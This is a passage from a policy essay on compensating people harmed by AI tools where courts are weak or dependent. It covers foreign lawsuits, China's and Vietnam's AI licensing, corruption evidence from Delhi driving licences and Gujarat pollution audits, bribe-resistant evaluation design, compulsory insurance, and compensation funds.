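Few claims succeed abroad. In 1987 the American law professor David Robertson surveyed lawyers whose cases US judges had sent to other countries. Fewer than 4 per cent of the 85 cases in his results had reached trial abroad. Many disputes never become lawsuits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but did not go ahead. None of the cases against Vedanta, BHP, Cisco or Meta has yet produced a final award of damages.

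Lawsuits abroad can make firms careful even if they rarely succeed. In the earlier example of 1,000 injured patients, the developer paid only €1.98 million for €50 million of harm, so it saved money by not running €5 million of tests. If the patients also had a 10 per cent chance of recovering the remaining €48 million abroad, the developer would expect to pay another €4.8 million, and running the tests would save it money. Any chance above about 6 per cent would be enough. Litigation funders prefer claims shared by many people, which are also the claims that dependent courts are most likely to block.

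The threat of a foreign judgment may also raise payments at home. The companies behind the Fundão dam signed a 170 billion real (about $32 billion) agreement with Brazilian authorities in October 2024, the same month the London trial began. The trial gave the companies a reason to finish negotiating, but the talks had been going on for years, so the timing does not prove that the trial caused the agreement.

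Another objection is that foreign judges end up setting local policy. Judge Keenan thought keeping the Bhopal case in New York would be a form of imperialism, although India's government had asked him to keep it. In the Mariana case, Brazil's own judges objected. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The Brazilian Supreme Court’s August 18 Ruling Presents Challenges*, the court held in August 2025 that an English court's order had no effect in Brazil, and that foreign laws have no effect there unless the Supreme Court expressly decides otherwise.

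This objection is stronger for AI than for a burst dam. Everyone agrees that a dam should not collapse, but a poor country may reasonably accept a triage tool that makes more mistakes than a Californian hospital would tolerate, because the alternative is no triage at all. A judge in California who applied Californian standards could drive the tool out of the poorer country. Applying the law of the patient's country reduces this risk, because the judge must then ask what care that country requires. The objection is weaker when the patient's government has stopped its own courts from deciding the question.

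The hardest case is a developer based in a country whose courts are not independent. A patient in Kazakhstan injured by a Chinese tool could sue in China. Chinese courts treat outsiders better than they did before 2014, but they are unlikely to help her against a company that the Chinese government protects. If she sues in Kazakhstan, she can collect only from assets there or in a country willing to enforce a Kazakh judgment. Weil warns that strict liability in one country may push AI development to places with weaker rules, which would make such cases more common. Kazakhstan's government has more influence over the developer before the sale, when it can still keep the tool out of its hospitals.

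## Licensing AI before harm occurs

A government can use its influence over a developer before the sale by requiring a licence to sell or use a product. The developer needs the licence even if all its money is in California.

A licence for the triage tool might require logs, tests on women, a nurse's review of low rankings and a new approval after each major update. Officials can check these conditions themselves, leave the job to an outside evaluator, or accept the developer's own declaration, which saves money but proves little.

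### China's register of AI services

In China, generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need clearance before launch. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), written by the law firm Haiwen & Partners, lists two steps, an algorithm filing and a security assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs both. Providers file the algorithm with the regulator's central office and the generative service with its provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026).

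The provider tests its own model first. Under a technical standard from 2024, it asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions, and refuse at most 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. Officials then review the results and test the model themselves.

An application that only calls a model already on the register needs a simpler registration with the local office. Every product must display its model's name and number, so customers and journalists can look up the model in the public list.

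| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | None yet |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Cui (2025) gives the totals for services in 2023 and 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the next figures. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest figures and reports that 133 services completed the filing in September and October.

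Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections, suspend a service, or have foreign services blocked, but they can impose fines only under other laws, such as those on data protection. In July 2026 the regulator announced that the first phase of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The two registers together held only 2,200 entries three months later, so most of those products cannot have been on them, and a register has little effect unless somebody also looks for unregistered products.

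The filing would do little to protect the woman in the triage case, because it covers services that generate content for the public, and the triage tool gives a ranking to a nurse. Even for a medical chatbot, only two of the 31 risks in the 2024 standard concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers. Most of the others concern political content, discrimination, and violations of commercial or personal rights.

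### Vietnam's certificates for high-risk systems

Vietnam's AI law, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025, deals more directly with injuries. A provider that classifies its system as medium or high risk must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal before the system goes into service.

A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment, which confirms that it meets the law's requirements on risk management, data quality, technical records and human supervision. The prime minister lists the high-risk systems that need a certificate from a registered or recognised assessor. For the rest, the provider can either hire an assessor or assess the system itself. Nobody may use a high-risk system that has not passed, and a significant change requires a new assessment. The triage tool therefore needs an outside assessment only if it is on the prime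 minister's list.

A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact point in Vietnam. If its system requires a certificate, it must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there, so the ministry has somebody to hold responsible.

Officials inspect high-risk systems periodically. If they find that a provider classified its system dishonestly, they can order a new classification or suspend the system. After a serious accident they can also demand a recall. The law leaves the size of fines to a government decree.

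Assessors must be independent and technically capable, and the state supervises them. But providers can choose and pay their own assessors, so an assessor that fails too many systems may lose customers.

### Buying a driving licence in Delhi

Regulation can work with smaller penalties than liability needs, so firms have less reason to corrupt it. That advantage disappears if officials sell approval cheaply enough. Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues followed 822 men who applied for driving licences in Delhi in 2004 and 2005 (*Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, 2006).

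The researchers randomly divided the men into three groups. One group would receive a bonus of 2,000 rupees (about $43) for getting a permanent licence within 31 days of a temporary one. The legal minimum wait is 30 days. Another group received free driving lessons, and the comparison group received neither. When the men had their licences, a driving school gave them a surprise test without knowing which group they belonged to.

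Men in the bonus group obtained licences more often than men in the comparison group, and about 18 days sooner. But 69 per cent of the bonus group's licence holders failed the surprise test, as did 61 per cent of the comparison group's, because they knew too little about cars for the examiner to take them on the road. Only 11 per cent of the licence holders who had been offered lessons failed. According to the working paper, their skill helped them only slightly to get a licence, although the published version, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007), reports that the lesson group had a higher success rate than the comparison group.

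More than 70 per cent of successful applicants for a driving licence hired an agent, an illegal but common middleman. Only 12 per cent of those who hired one took the official driving test, compared with 94 per cent of the others. Hiring an agent raised the total cost by about 720 rupees, or $15. Only seven men paid an official directly.

Good drivers had reason to hire agents too, because examiners failed about a third of the people who took the official test without one, and failed good and bad drivers at about the same rate. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that officials did this to extract more bribes.

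To find out what money could buy, the researchers then sent actors to 224 agents with different problems.

| The actor's problem | Agents who said they could get him a licence |
|---|---|
| He cannot drive and has no time to learn | 100% |
| He has no proof of age | 80% |
| He has no proof of residence | 50% |
| He needs the licence before the 30-day minimum | 8% |
| He cannot come to the office again | 5% |

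Agents charged only about 60 rupees more to a man who could not drive than to one who could. According to the researchers, an official's superiors can check dates and documents afterwards, but not whether an applicant knew how to drive. The requirement to know how to drive, which mattered most for safety, was therefore the easiest to evade.

An AI licence could fail in the same way. A ministry can easily confirm that a developer submitted a test report on time, even if the evaluator who wrote it never ran the tool. The Delhi study covered only men seeking a cheap licence. Bribes for an AI licence would be larger, but so would the profits from approval.

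### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factories in the experiment hired private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent their reports to the state regulator. On paper, auditors needed technical qualifications and new certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

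Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups, one of which kept the old system. In the other group, they made four changes over two years:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) per factory from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
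- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers made unannounced visits to factories under the old system. For one important air pollutant, auditors had reported 7 per cent of these factories above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Auditors had put 73 per cent of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the engineers found 19 per cent in that range. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

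The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest firms. Factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

The experiment does not show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They also ran the lottery themselves and raised the money for the fund, whereas a corrupt ministry could rig a lottery or favour certain auditors. Gujarat's regulator was already willing to punish factories, and had cut off utilities to about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. Honest reports do much less good if the officials who read them want to protect the developer.

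### Designing an AI licence that is hard to buy

Like Gujarat's old system, Vietnam's law lets the provider choose and pay its own assessor. Vietnam could keep the assessors but assign them by public lottery and have developers pay the fees into a central fund. The law already promises to help small firms with the cost of assessment, and the state could pay that money into the same fund.

Software is easier to recheck than a factory chimney's emissions, which change from day to day. If the developer deposits a copy of the triage tool with the regulator, two evaluators can run that copy on the same 2,000 patient records a month apart and should get nearly identical scores. Hospitals can also compare the digital fingerprint of their own copy with that of the approved version to check that the developer has not quietly replaced it.

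The test records must stay secret, or the developer can train the tool to pass. A corrupt official could sell the records instead of selling a favourable report, so evaluators should draw a new sample of records for each developer.

Random assignment does not prevent corruption on its own. Moscow's commercial courts also assign cases at random, and some of their judges are still corrupt. Repeating some of the tests gives the evaluator a reason to be honest, but only if the evaluator has enough to lose.

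Suppose the triage tool has a fault that would cost the developer €4 million to fix, so the developer would pay up to that much for a false report. The evaluator expects to make a profit of €1 million a year for ten more years, and will lose all of it if a second evaluator exposes the report. If the regulator repeats 20 per cent of tests, a false report costs the evaluator €2 million on average, so both sides gain from any bribe between €2 million and €4 million. If the regulator repeats half of them, the expected cost rises to €5 million, which is more than the developer would pay.

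An evaluator that plans to leave the business in two years has only €2 million to lose, and would take the bribe even if the regulator repeated every test. Bribery is even harder to deter when nobody can fix the fault, because the developer may then pay most of what it expects to earn from the tool, possibly tens of millions of euros, for a false report. In such cases, the regulator needs either heavier sanctions, such as prosecuting evaluators, or two evaluators who do not know each other's identity.

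Evaluators can also demand money from a developer whose tool is safe, as the Delhi examiners may have done indirectly by failing good drivers. If the developer earns €26 million a year after paying for its tests, an evaluator could demand up to about €2 million just by threatening to delay the licence by a month. The developer should therefore have the right to a second test by another evaluator, chosen by lottery, and the result should be public.

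Regulators can also test the evaluators by submitting a copy of a triage tool that ranks women with jaw pain too low, under an invented company name, to see whether it passes. This resembles sending actors to the Delhi agents and costs much less than building a faulty factory.

These methods need several competent evaluators. About 40 audit firms took part in Gujarat, but a small country may have only one or two firms that can examine medical AI. Such a country could add foreign evaluators to the lottery, which would also make it harder for a local developer to know whom to bribe.

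Publishing the results makes each of these checks more useful. For every application, the regulator should publish the version tested, the scores, the evaluator's name and whether it approved or refused the application. Chinese announcements list the services that completed the filing but not how many applications failed. A detailed report would also help an injured patient, because her lawyer could use it to show that the developer knew the tool was weaker for women.

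### Relying on foreign approvals

Small countries rarely have the staff to evaluate every new medicine, so many rely partly on foreign regulators. Singapore offers a shorter review for medicines that several regulators it trusts have approved. Since 2009, Georgia has allowed companies to sell medicines that certain foreign regulators have approved, without doing a full evaluation of its own. A government could do the same with AI, for example by allowing hospitals to use a triage tool that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared as a medical device.

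Accepting approvals from trusted foreign regulators makes corruption much harder. An official in the importing country cannot sell an American approval, and anyone can look one up in the American regulator's public database. Vietnam's law encourages mutual recognition of conformity assessments with other countries. The legislature should name the trusted regulators in the law itself, because a ministry that can add regulators to the list can add one that approves everything.

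An approval covers a particular version, use and group of patients. A tool that works well in Boston may do worse in Almaty, where patients describe their symptoms in Kazakh or Russian and have different illnesses. An evaluator in Kazakhstan could test it on a few hundred local records, which would take far less work than a complete review.

Foreign approvals also don't cover tools that nobody has submitted abroad. A local company that sells only to its own health ministry would have to pay for a foreign review or go through the domestic system, where it has the most influence. Many AI products, including most general chatbots, don't need safety approval in the countries whose regulators others trust. A Chinese filing is not a substitute, because it provides little evidence of whether medical advice is accurate.

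Relying on a foreign regulator also means accepting its standards, which may be too strict for a poor country with no other form of triage. The country can still license cheaper tools itself, but developers that could not pass abroad will probably use that route.

### Favoured firms and local promoters

Licensing can protect large companies from competitors. If certification costs €500,000, a developer with €30 million in annual sales spends less than 2 per cent of its sales on certification, while a start-up with €1 million spends half. Vietnam offers small firms free templates, training and help with assessment costs. In China, a small firm can avoid the full filing by building on a model already on the register, but it then depends on the larger company that owns the model.

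China's register is growing, so the system has not closed the market, but the register does not show how many firms gave up. Foreign products can also complete the process. Yicai (2026) reported in November that Apple's AI service had completed a filing that covers the company's tablets and laptops. Chambers notes, however, that restrictions on foreign investment may apply to generative AI.

Licensing officials may also want the firms they examine to succeed. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) advertises that the city has 30 per cent of the country's registered models. The city's internet office gives applicants one-on-one guidance, and the average filing now takes two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Faster decisions help honest developers, and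 guidance may lead them to fix faults before they apply. But an office that boasts about approvals has a reason not to refuse applications. A city that wants to promote AI should assign promotion and the review of applications to different offices.

Separating the office that oversees AI from the one that buys it helps less when both answer to the same people. Vietnam's science ministry, not its health ministry, receives notifications about AI, which might protect the process from officials who have already bought a triage tool. But both ministries answer to the same party leadership. Vietnamese agencies that use high-risk AI must publish an assessment of its effects, but they write it themselves and can leave out state secrets.

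### Censorship and refused applicants

A licence can force developers to censor their products. In its July 2026 digital rights report, the advocacy group Human Rights in China finds that Chinese political requirements increasingly shape the design and operation of AI systems. Russia fined Google after it left videos online, but a developer that needs a licence has to satisfy the censors before releasing its product. This censorship happens without a court case, and the public may never know which answers the developer removed.

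Legislators can reduce the risk of censorship by licensing particular uses, such as medical triage, driverless buses and lending, where evaluators can measure injuries or money lost. A general licence for chatbots, by contrast, gives officials power over what people can read. The law might also list the only grounds for refusing a licence and exclude political content from them. A government that wants to censor will ignore or repeal such limits, so critics have good reason to oppose any general licence where one party controls both the legislature and the courts.

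Developers also need a way to challenge a refusal, but courts that are not independent may not judge every challenge fairly. Chinese judges quite often rule against officials over routine permits but almost never in political cases, so they might correct a mistaken refusal of a triage tool but uphold the refusal of a chatbot that criticised the Party. A second evaluator can correct some mistakes without a judge, and written reasons make an unfair refusal easier to expose. A deadline also helps, provided that undecided applications then go to another evaluator. If they were approved automatically, a bribed official could let a dangerous tool through by doing nothing.

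### Signs that licensing has failed

Outsiders can often see that a licensing system is failing before they can prove bribery. Each sign below also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every application succeeds | Weak applicants drop out or fix their products first | Submit a tool with a deliberate fault |
| Developers keep choosing the same evaluator | Only that evaluator has the skills | Have another evaluator repeat some of its tests |
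| Scores bunch just above the pass mark | Developers stop improving once they expect to pass | See whether repeated tests also bunch there |
| An evaluation costs less than the tests would | The evaluator has automated the work | Ask for the tool's answer to every test record |
| Good tools fail as often as bad ones | The test measures the wrong thing | Compare scores with results in hospitals |
| Most successful applicants hire a consultant | The forms are complicated | Compare the test scores of applicants with and without one |
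| Disfavoured firms wait much longer | Their applications are incomplete | Compare firms whose tools have the same foreign approvals |

Suppose a licensing office approves 95 of the 100 triage tools it receives in a year, and the national audit office also secretly submits ten tools with serious faults. If the licensing office rejects nine of the ten, its high approval rate probably means that real applicants prepare well. If it approves eight, hospitals should stop relying on the licence and test the tools they already use.

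## Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

A patient injured by a licensed AI tool still needs compensation, but the developer may be poor, abroad or well protected. Compulsory liability insurance secures the money in advance by barring firms from selling or using a product until an insurer has agreed to pay the people it harms. A compensation fund collects money from an industry or from taxpayers and pays injured people directly, often regardless of whether anyone was careless.

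### What an insurer can do instead of a judge

Before covering a triage tool, an insurer can ask how the developer tested it on women, then refuse cover if the testing was bad or charge more if it was mediocre. A judge in a negligence case examines the same conduct, but only after someone is hurt. When a patient is injured, the insurer can read the hospital's records and pay her without a trial, which is how insurers settle most road accident claims.

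Insurance also deals with judgment-proof firms, which have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that does $50 million of harm. A precaution costing $300,000 a year would cut the chance to 1 per cent. If the developer owns $5 million and has no insurance, it can lose at most $5 million. The precaution would save it only $50,000 a year on average, so it would not pay for the precaution.

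Now suppose the law requires $50 million of cover. The insurer expects to pay an average of $1 million a year without the precaution and $500,000 with it. If the premium reflects this, the precaution costs the developer $300,000 and saves it $500,000.

That calculation assumes that the insurer pays every valid claim. If it pays only one in five, because claimants give up when they expect to lose in court, the precaution lowers the premium by only $100,000. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer skips it. The precaution breaks even when the insurer pays 60 per cent of valid claims. Compulsory insurance therefore makes up for a firm's inability to pay damages, but not for bad courts.

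Even where courts are good, claims may not reach 60 per cent. In the New York hospital study, only one in fifteen patients injured by negligence received anything, and at that rate the precaution would save about $33,000. But an accident that does $50 million of harm would attract more attention than most hospital injuries, so more of its victims would probably claim.

An insurer may have reasons to pay that do not depend on judges. The regulator can revoke the insurer's licence, and some countries give claimants a cheaper route than a lawsuit. Since 2019, for example, Russia has required most consumers with motor insurance disputes to go to a financial ombudsman before they can sue.

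Insurance can also make courts more corrupt. A hospital facing a €500,000 claim would not spend €2 million to corrupt a court. An insurer that covers 200 such hospitals may face €100 million in similar claims, so it would save money by spending the €2 million.

Insured firms may also become less careful because somebody else bears the loss, a problem called moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. The insurer can monitor the firm, leave it with part of each loss, make cover conditional on safety practices, or refuse to pay if the firm breaks the terms. Trout thinks these efforts work best against catastrophic accidents that hurt third parties, because customers already punish firms for products that hurt them.

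Trout recommends requiring developers of the most capable AI models to insure against catastrophic risks only. A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would provide the cover. The law would forbid developers to use a captive, which is an insurer they own themselves. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research. The analysis assumes that courts work properly, and its list of reasons firms become careless does not include protection by judges.

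The ban on captive insurers would matter even more in a country whose courts are not independent. If a state-owned developer could buy cover from a state-owned insurer, the policy might satisfy the law without anyone checking the AI tool or expecting to pay claims.

### Insurance clauses in AI laws

Article 14 of Vietnam's AI law encourages but does not require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to buy civil liability insurance or "apply other suitable measures" to guarantee compensation, which might include a bank guarantee. Deployers must pay even when they have followed every rule, so a small clinic without insurance could go bankrupt over one injury. Requiring insurance would mainly help patients of private clinics, because the treasury already backs state hospitals. Patients of state hospitals have more reason to worry about whether a judge will rule against the hospital than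 whether it can pay.

Kazakhstan came closer to making insurance compulsory. The lower house first passed a bill that provided only for voluntary insurance. The Senate sent it back with several amendments, including one that made liability insurance for AI mandatory, and the lower house accepted them all, according to Kupbayeva in *Kazakhstan's Parliament passes Artificial Intelligence law*.

The law Kazakhstan enacted is much vaguer than what parliament announced. Article 24 provides for insurance of AI liability and AI risks "in accordance with the laws" of the country, but does not specify who must buy cover, how much they need, or what happens to those who go without. A separate statute settles these points for motor insurance, and AI needs similar rules before an official could fine a hospital for having no policy. Whether a Kazakh hospital must insure its triage tool therefore depends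 on whether the country's insurance legislation contains such rules.

China's government has treated insurance as industrial policy. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the government has announced measures to make AI insurance cheaper and easier for businesses to get. Cheap cover helps injured people if the insurer pays. But where the state owns the insurer and promotes the developer, a low premium may be a subsidy, so a hospital should not treat it as evidence that the tool is safe.

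### Will anyone sell the cover?

A legal duty to insure works only if insurers will cover the risk. In 2026 many American insurers prepared to exclude AI risks from their ordinary policies, while a few specialist insurers sold cover for them.

*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional clauses from Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. Another excludes only defamation and similar harms. The third excludes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers a firm's products and finished work.

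In July a lawyer told Jergler that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use these AI exclusion clauses. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that they were on thousands of policies by September. More than 60 insurers asked American state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI, and CSIS cites a news report that the regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests.

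Under these clauses, the hospital's policy may still cover the woman's injury in the triage case if the tool ranks patients with a simple statistical formula. But if a language model reads the nurse's notes and writes the ranking, the insurer may be able to refuse. Nobody in the emergency room would know which kind of tool was in use. John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

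Other insurers, by contrast, are adding or confirming AI cover. Cowbell announced a separate policy for American businesses that use AI agents (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026), and in December Coalition added wording to its cyber policies that confirms cover for some AI losses (Insurance Journal, *Markets/Coverages*, 2026). Some British insurers now write AI cover explicitly into their main commercial policies (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*).

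*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a public position, they offered cover in 52.7 per cent of the combinations, left it unclear in 27.5 per cent and excluded it in 19.7 per cent. The study measures what insurers advertise, so it probably overstates what they would pay. None of the products covers the combined losses if one widely used model failed and harmed the customers of thousands of firms at once.

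The available cover is small. CSIS reports a limit of $25 million to $50 million per customer, and says even OpenAI could get only about $300 million. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurer-funded research body, says generative AI is hard to cover mainly because the largest possible losses are too big, average losses are high, and insurers know too little about what their customers are doing. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer billions in cover by 2030, but only if the industry works together on things like incident data, standards and monitoring.

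These figures come mostly from the United States and Britain. Insurers in small countries usually pass much of their risk to large international reinsurers, so they will struggle to offer more cover than those reinsurers accept. If a legislature required $50 million of cover for every triage tool, only the largest developers might be able to buy it. It would do better to start with an amount of cover that insurers already sell, and have a fund pay for losses above that amount.

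### Nuclear accidents

Two treaties, signed in Paris in 1960 and Vienna in 1963, set very similar rules for nuclear accidents. Only the plant's operator is liable, whether or not it was careful. It must hold insurance or another guarantee, and if that falls short, the country where the plant stands must make up the difference, up to a set limit. A farmer with contaminated fields does not have to work out whether the operator's staff or a supplier's valve was at fault. Under the same rule, a patient harmed by an AI tool would not have to choose between suing the hospital, the developer and the firm that adapted the tool.

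Judges still decide disputed claims, and under both treaties these are generally judges in the country where the accident happened. All victims then claim in the same courts and from the same pool of money, which works well if the courts are independent. Russia is a party to the Vienna treaty, and a state company owns its nuclear plants. After an accident at one of them, victims in neighboring countries would have to ask Russian judges to rule against the Russian state.

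The Soviet Union had joined neither the Paris nor the Vienna convention on nuclear liability when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. Governments in western Europe compensated their own farmers and recovered nothing from Moscow.

Japan was also outside the treaties at the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, but its law followed similar principles. The operator, TEPCO, had the required cover of 120 billion yen, then about $1.5 billion. It has since paid more than 10 trillion yen, over 80 times as much, mostly with money that the state advanced. An official committee published guidelines on the value of each kind of loss, and a free mediation centre helped people who disputed TEPCO's offers.

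Few compensation claims from the Fukushima nuclear accident needed a trial, but the trials influenced the official compensation guidelines. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court let stand several judgments that awarded evacuees more than the amounts in the guidelines, and the committee that set the guidelines then raised them. If the judges had protected the plant's operator, the guidelines might not have changed.

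American nuclear reactor operators insure one another. Each site carries $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must pay up to about $166 million per reactor, bringing total cover to about $16 billion. Each company can therefore lose money through another's carelessness. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

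CSIS wants the US Congress to prepare a similar arrangement for catastrophic AI losses, with a government backstop, and GovAI suggests that the leading developers could form a mutual insurer. Such schemes work only if enough firms can pay into them. A country with two local AI developers could not copy them, and if both firms had close ties to the government, neither would have much reason to report the other.

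### Oil spills and the Venezuelan judgments

An oil spill resembles an injury from imported software in that the company responsible often has no assets in the country where the harm occurs. Under treaties that date from 1969 and 1971, the shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit and must carry insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. An international fund in London pays for damage above that limit, up to a ceiling for each spill. Companies that import large amounts of oil by sea into member countries finance the fund.

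The fund's staff and the insurer examine claims together and settle most of them. Anyone who disagrees can sue in the country where the damage occurred. Other member countries must enforce a final judgment against the fund, unless the claimant obtained it by fraud or the fund had no fair chance to defend itself.

In February 1997 the Greek tanker *Nissos Amorgos* ran aground on the approach to Lake Maracaibo in Venezuela and spilled about 3,600 tonnes of crude oil. Shrimp fishermen, seafood processors and the state oil company settled for about $24 million. The Venezuelan state also claimed about $60 million for environmental damage. In 2010 a criminal court in Maracaibo ordered the captain, the shipowner and its insurer, Gard, to pay this sum, and higher courts upheld the order. Under the treaty on liability for oil spills, the owner and insurer should have paid no more than about $7 million.

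The fund refused to pay the rest. It argued that the state's claim came too late and that the sum was based on theoretical models of environmental damage, which its members had agreed in 1980 not to accept. Gard sued the fund in London, where the High Court ruled in 2014 that the fund was immune. Its members, most of whom had already moved to a newer fund, dissolved it at the end of that year.

The fund also rejected a Venezuelan judgment over the *Plate Princess*, a tanker that spilled only about three tonnes of oil in 1997. The fund alleged that the fishermen's documents were false and that it had not received a fair hearing.

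Venezuela's government had packed the supreme court with its supporters in 2004, so the fund had reason to be suspicious. But the fund was deciding whether it owed money itself, and the London ruling meant that no English court would review its decision. A fund that pays whatever a national court orders lets a court that is not independent charge a whole industry abroad for a political claim, but if the fund can refuse, honest claimants lose their protection too. The fishermen who settled early did much better than anyone who depended on a judgment.

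An AI fund could reduce disputes like the one over the *Nissos Amorgos* by fixing the payment for each kind of injury in advance. It could also exclude claims by governments, which were central to that dispute.

### South Africa's Road Accident Fund

South Africa has fairly independent courts, but claims under its road accident scheme have overwhelmed both the scheme and the courts. The Road Accident Fund compensates people injured by careless drivers, using a levy of a little over two rand (about 12 US cents) on each litre of fuel. Since 2008, victims have generally been unable to sue the driver, and only the seriously injured get money for pain and suffering.

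Victims who claim from South Africa's Road Accident Fund must still prove that the driver was negligent, so every disputed claim needs lawyers, expert witnesses and a judge. An official commission recommended in 2002 that the fund should pay without proof of fault, but parliament rejected a bill to do this in 2020. That year the fund also ended its contracts with outside law firms. In many cases nobody then represented it in court, so judges heard only the claimant's evidence. By 2025 the High Court in Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, was setting trial dates as late as 2031, and it began to require mediation before trial.

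The levy also gives drivers no financial reason to be careful, because a reckless driver pays the same per litre as a careful one and neither pays more after an accident.

### What keeps firms careful when fault does not matter?

A no-fault scheme pays people without requiring proof that anyone was careless, which would remove the issue the Road Accident Fund spends the most money resolving. Claimants usually still have to prove causation, though, and officials could argue that the woman in the triage case was disabled by her heart disease, not by the delay.

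| Scheme | Who decides claims | Who pays | What encourages care |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's accident compensation, since 1974 | A state corporation, with appeals to a court | Employers, earners, vehicle owners and taxpayers | Employers' levies partly follow their claims, but hospitals pay nothing extra when they injure patients |
| American workers' compensation | Usually an insurer, then a state board | Employers | Larger employers' premiums follow their claims |
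| American vaccine injury programme | Special masters attached to a federal court | Buyers of vaccines, through a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents | The drug regulator, since the tax is the same for safe and less safe vaccines |
| International oil pollution fund | The fund, then national courts | Oil importers | The shipowner's own premiums, and inspections in port |

The way a scheme charges the people who cause injuries seems to affect safety. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1990 that over a fifth more Americans would have died at work without workers' compensation. But Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that traffic deaths rose when American states restricted lawsuits between drivers and had each driver's own insurer pay instead.

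Flat contributions to a compensation fund give developers little reason to take precautions. In the earlier example, the $300,000 precaution prevents an average of $500,000 of harm a year. If 50 developers share the fund's costs equally, a developer that takes the precaution saves only $10,000 a year in contributions. If the fund instead charges each developer for the injuries its own products cause, the developer saves the full $500,000, and nobody has to prove in court that it was careless.

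The charge to developers also has to reflect victims' actual losses. China's compensation plan for victims of contaminated infant formula reached about nine in ten families, but most received very little. If a fund reached nine in ten victims, paid each a tenth of their loss and billed developers for what it paid, it would charge them for only 9 per cent of the harm. The precaution would then save developers $45,000, less than it would if an insurer paid one claim in five in full. A fund that could not afford full compensation could still bill developers for the full harm and spend the difference on inspections.

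*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes "AI guarantee schemes" modelled partly on the schemes that protect bank customers when a bank fails. They would pay people whose lawsuits have little chance because nobody could have foreseen the harm, or because the case would be too expensive or complicated. The AI industry would provide at least part of the money. The schemes are meant as a backup to ordinary liability, but in a country whose courts are not independent, people would often have to turn to them first. They would then have to handle far more claims and would need much more money.

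*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* asks whether the public should pay for the risks of a private technology. Vaccines protect people who never receive them, but many AI products have no comparable public benefit. This is a good reason to make developers finance the compensation fund, with taxpayers covering only systems that the state uses.

### Running a fund without independent judges

The officials who run a compensation fund can be no more independent than the judges they replace. If a health ministry bought an AI triage tool and also runs the fund, it has a reason to reject claims that would reveal the tool's mistakes. The fund should answer to a different body, and the law should give its officials little discretion.

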